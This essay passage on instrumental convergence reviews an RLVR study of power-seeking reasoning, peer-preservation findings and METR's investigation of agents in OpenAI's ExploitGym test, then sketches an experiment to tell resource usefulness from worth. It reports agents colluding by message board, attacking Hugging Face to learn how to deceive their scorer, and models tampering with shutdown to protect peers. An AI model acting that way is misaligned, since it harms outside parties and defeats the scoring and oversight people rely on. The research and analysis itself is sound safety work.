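*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examined the effect of training by testing one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen points in its later training. Each time, it answered the 76 prompts of InstrumentalEval, from the 2025 paper *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, which cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted actions. A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of this kind.

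After the model had learned from example answers, 25.0% of its responses showed such reasoning. The rate rose to 38.2% after a stage that trained the model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. It reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, but fell to 11.8% by the end of that stage. This fall is not what we would expect if rewarding a model for success steadily made it more inclined to seek power.

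With 76 prompts, each answer moves the rate by more than a percentage point, so some of the ups and downs are noise. The overall fall is probably real, because 13 answers lost the reasoning between the first point and the last, and only 3 gained it. But a second judging model agreed with GPT-4o on only about 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The model had nothing to gain or lose, since it only wrote text. Alparslan and colleagues say that an answer expressing such reasoning doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal. At most, it shows that the model can explain why survival or resources would help.

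Some behaviour doesn't fit the picture of an agent serving its own goal. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects findings in which models protected other models from shutdown by inflating those models' scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism, often with no explicit incentive. If a model's goal is to finish its own task, saving another model brings it no obvious benefit in either sense. A test that only counts resistance to shutdown would record this behaviour as power-seeking whatever the reason for it.

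### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and why. It was written by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

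Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified weakness can't be used to get the flag. Agents on the message board soon worked out how to produce their flags another way. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the specified weakness, so they started looking for a way to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

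METR's evidence suggests that stealing solutions was a common motive for the agents' break-in, but usually not the main one. OpenAI had given it as the reason, in an account The Decoder relayed earlier. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in credentials or access to shared infrastructure more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. The primary motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

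These numbers are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the agents' reasoning into categories, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

Access to Hugging Face would probably not have improved the agents' scores. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have had a perfect score by handing in the flags they had already worked out. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea of how access would serve their objective and hoped to find something interesting. The argument that agents will seek power because it would help them leaves out agents that are wrong about what would help.

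It is harder to say whether the attack was their best option given what they believed. An agent that thinks its task is impossible and cares only about its score expects to gain nothing from honest work, so even a small chance of fooling the scorer can look worth taking. In terms of the earlier inequality, $V_{\text{alternative}}$ was close to zero, and the agent had almost nothing to lose by failing.

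Some agents did weigh such things explicitly. Just before submitting its flag, one considered a risky way of interfering with the scoring. It thought interfering would help only if the flag was wrong, which it considered less than 5% likely, and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining the submission. It decided the possible benefit wasn't worth the risk and dropped the plan.

Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One that still had a large budget hesitated, but it believed it had already disqualified itself and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But agents also shared discoveries and built tools for others when they had nothing to gain themselves, and METR saw little sign of free-riding. This was a mistake if each agent's goal was only its own score, but it makes more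 sense if they also cared about the other agents' success. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how their behaviour arose.

The incident looks like instrumental convergence in one respect. Agents with many different target programs all sought the same general-purpose things, including credentials, internet access and control of shared systems. But they were all pursuing versions of a single narrow goal, which was to satisfy the same scorer, so we can't conclude that agents with unrelated goals would have done the same.

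Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they usually carried on. As one put it, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent declined to take part because the attack was malicious. Another wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

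One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator helped it do so. This explanation fits most of what METR found, except the sacrifices for other agents. Agents focused only on a task can still do harm, since the ones that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test.

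The attack is far more serious than a game agent hoarding keys, so it weakens Thorstad's suggestion that known failures mostly involve simple systems and mild errors. It still falls well short of the catastrophic pursuit claim. The agents were pursuing a good score, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The investigators didn't examine whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

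### A test that would separate the two senses of benefit

In a better test, researchers would keep the resource equally useful and change only whether it was worth pursuing. Suppose an agent translates 10 pages an hour, so it will finish 100 pages in the 10 hours it has, and faster processors would double its speed. The researchers would first give some agents the processors and check that they produce about 200 pages. This would show that the processors help with this task, so nobody would have to guess.

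Other agents have to stop work for $k$ hours to try to get the processors. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and if it fails they carry on at the old speed. An agent that tries can expect to finish

$$10\,(1+p)\,(10-k)$$

pages. The researchers can now change one thing at a time.

| What the researchers set up | If the agent seeks the processors | Its best alternative | Worth seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
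| Two hours to get them, 90% chance of success | 152 pages | 100 pages | Yes |
| Higher price: six hours instead of two | 76 pages | 100 pages | No |
| More risk: 20% chance of success | 96 pages | 100 pages | No |
| Better alternative: other work worth 160 pages | 152 pages | 160 pages | No |
| Different goal: finish 20 pages as soon as possible | 3.1 hours | 2 hours | No |

The agent would do better in every row if it had the processors from the start, but trying to get them is its best course only in the top row. An agent that seeks them only in that row is behaving as though it had weighed the drawbacks of getting them as well as the advantage of having them. If it seeks them in all five rows, it is either responding only to the advantage of having them or acting out of a habit of collecting processors. A version with useless processors, like the useless shortcut in the office jobs, would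 help to distinguish these two explanations.

The researchers could also raise the chance of success, $p$, gradually. If seeking the processors takes two hours, it becomes worthwhile when $p$ is above 25%. If agents start trying at about that point, that would be good evidence that they are comparing whole plans. If they start at 5%, they are giving up pages for the sake of processors, which would be a more worrying sign than any of the rates above.

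They should then repeat the test with the processors forbidden, to measure how reluctant an agent is to break the rule. Suppose it now starts trying only when $p$ reaches 60%. At that point it expects 128 pages from the attempt and 100 from ordinary work, so obeying the rule is worth about 28 pages to it. Another agent might obey when obeying loses it 5 pages but disobey when obeying loses it 50. It would look safe in a test that offered only the first choice.

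The agents have to know the odds, because otherwise a bad decision might just reflect a bad estimate. Researchers could state the chance of success in the instructions, or ask the agents for their own estimates in separate runs. It took an investigation to discover that the Hugging Face agents had misjudged the scorer. The choices should also look like ordinary work, so that the agents don't suspect a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which an agent clearly said that it might be in a test, but they can't rule out that others suspected it without saying so.

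To test convergence, the researchers would have to vary the goal much more widely than in the table. They could assign dozens of unrelated tasks, some open-ended and some quickly finished, and record the share in which agents seek the same resource at the same price. They should include tasks that the resource doesn't help with, since an agent that collects processors when its task is to wait quietly isn't collecting them as a means to anything.

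Even then, all the goals would come from instructions, and the shutdown experiments suggest that a further instruction can often override those. Some agents should therefore get their goal through training, with no mention of it in the prompt. If a trained goal leads an agent to pay more for processors than an instructed one does, or to ignore a clear rule against taking them, adding a sentence to the prompt will be a much weaker safeguard than it was when Gemini was solving maths problems.
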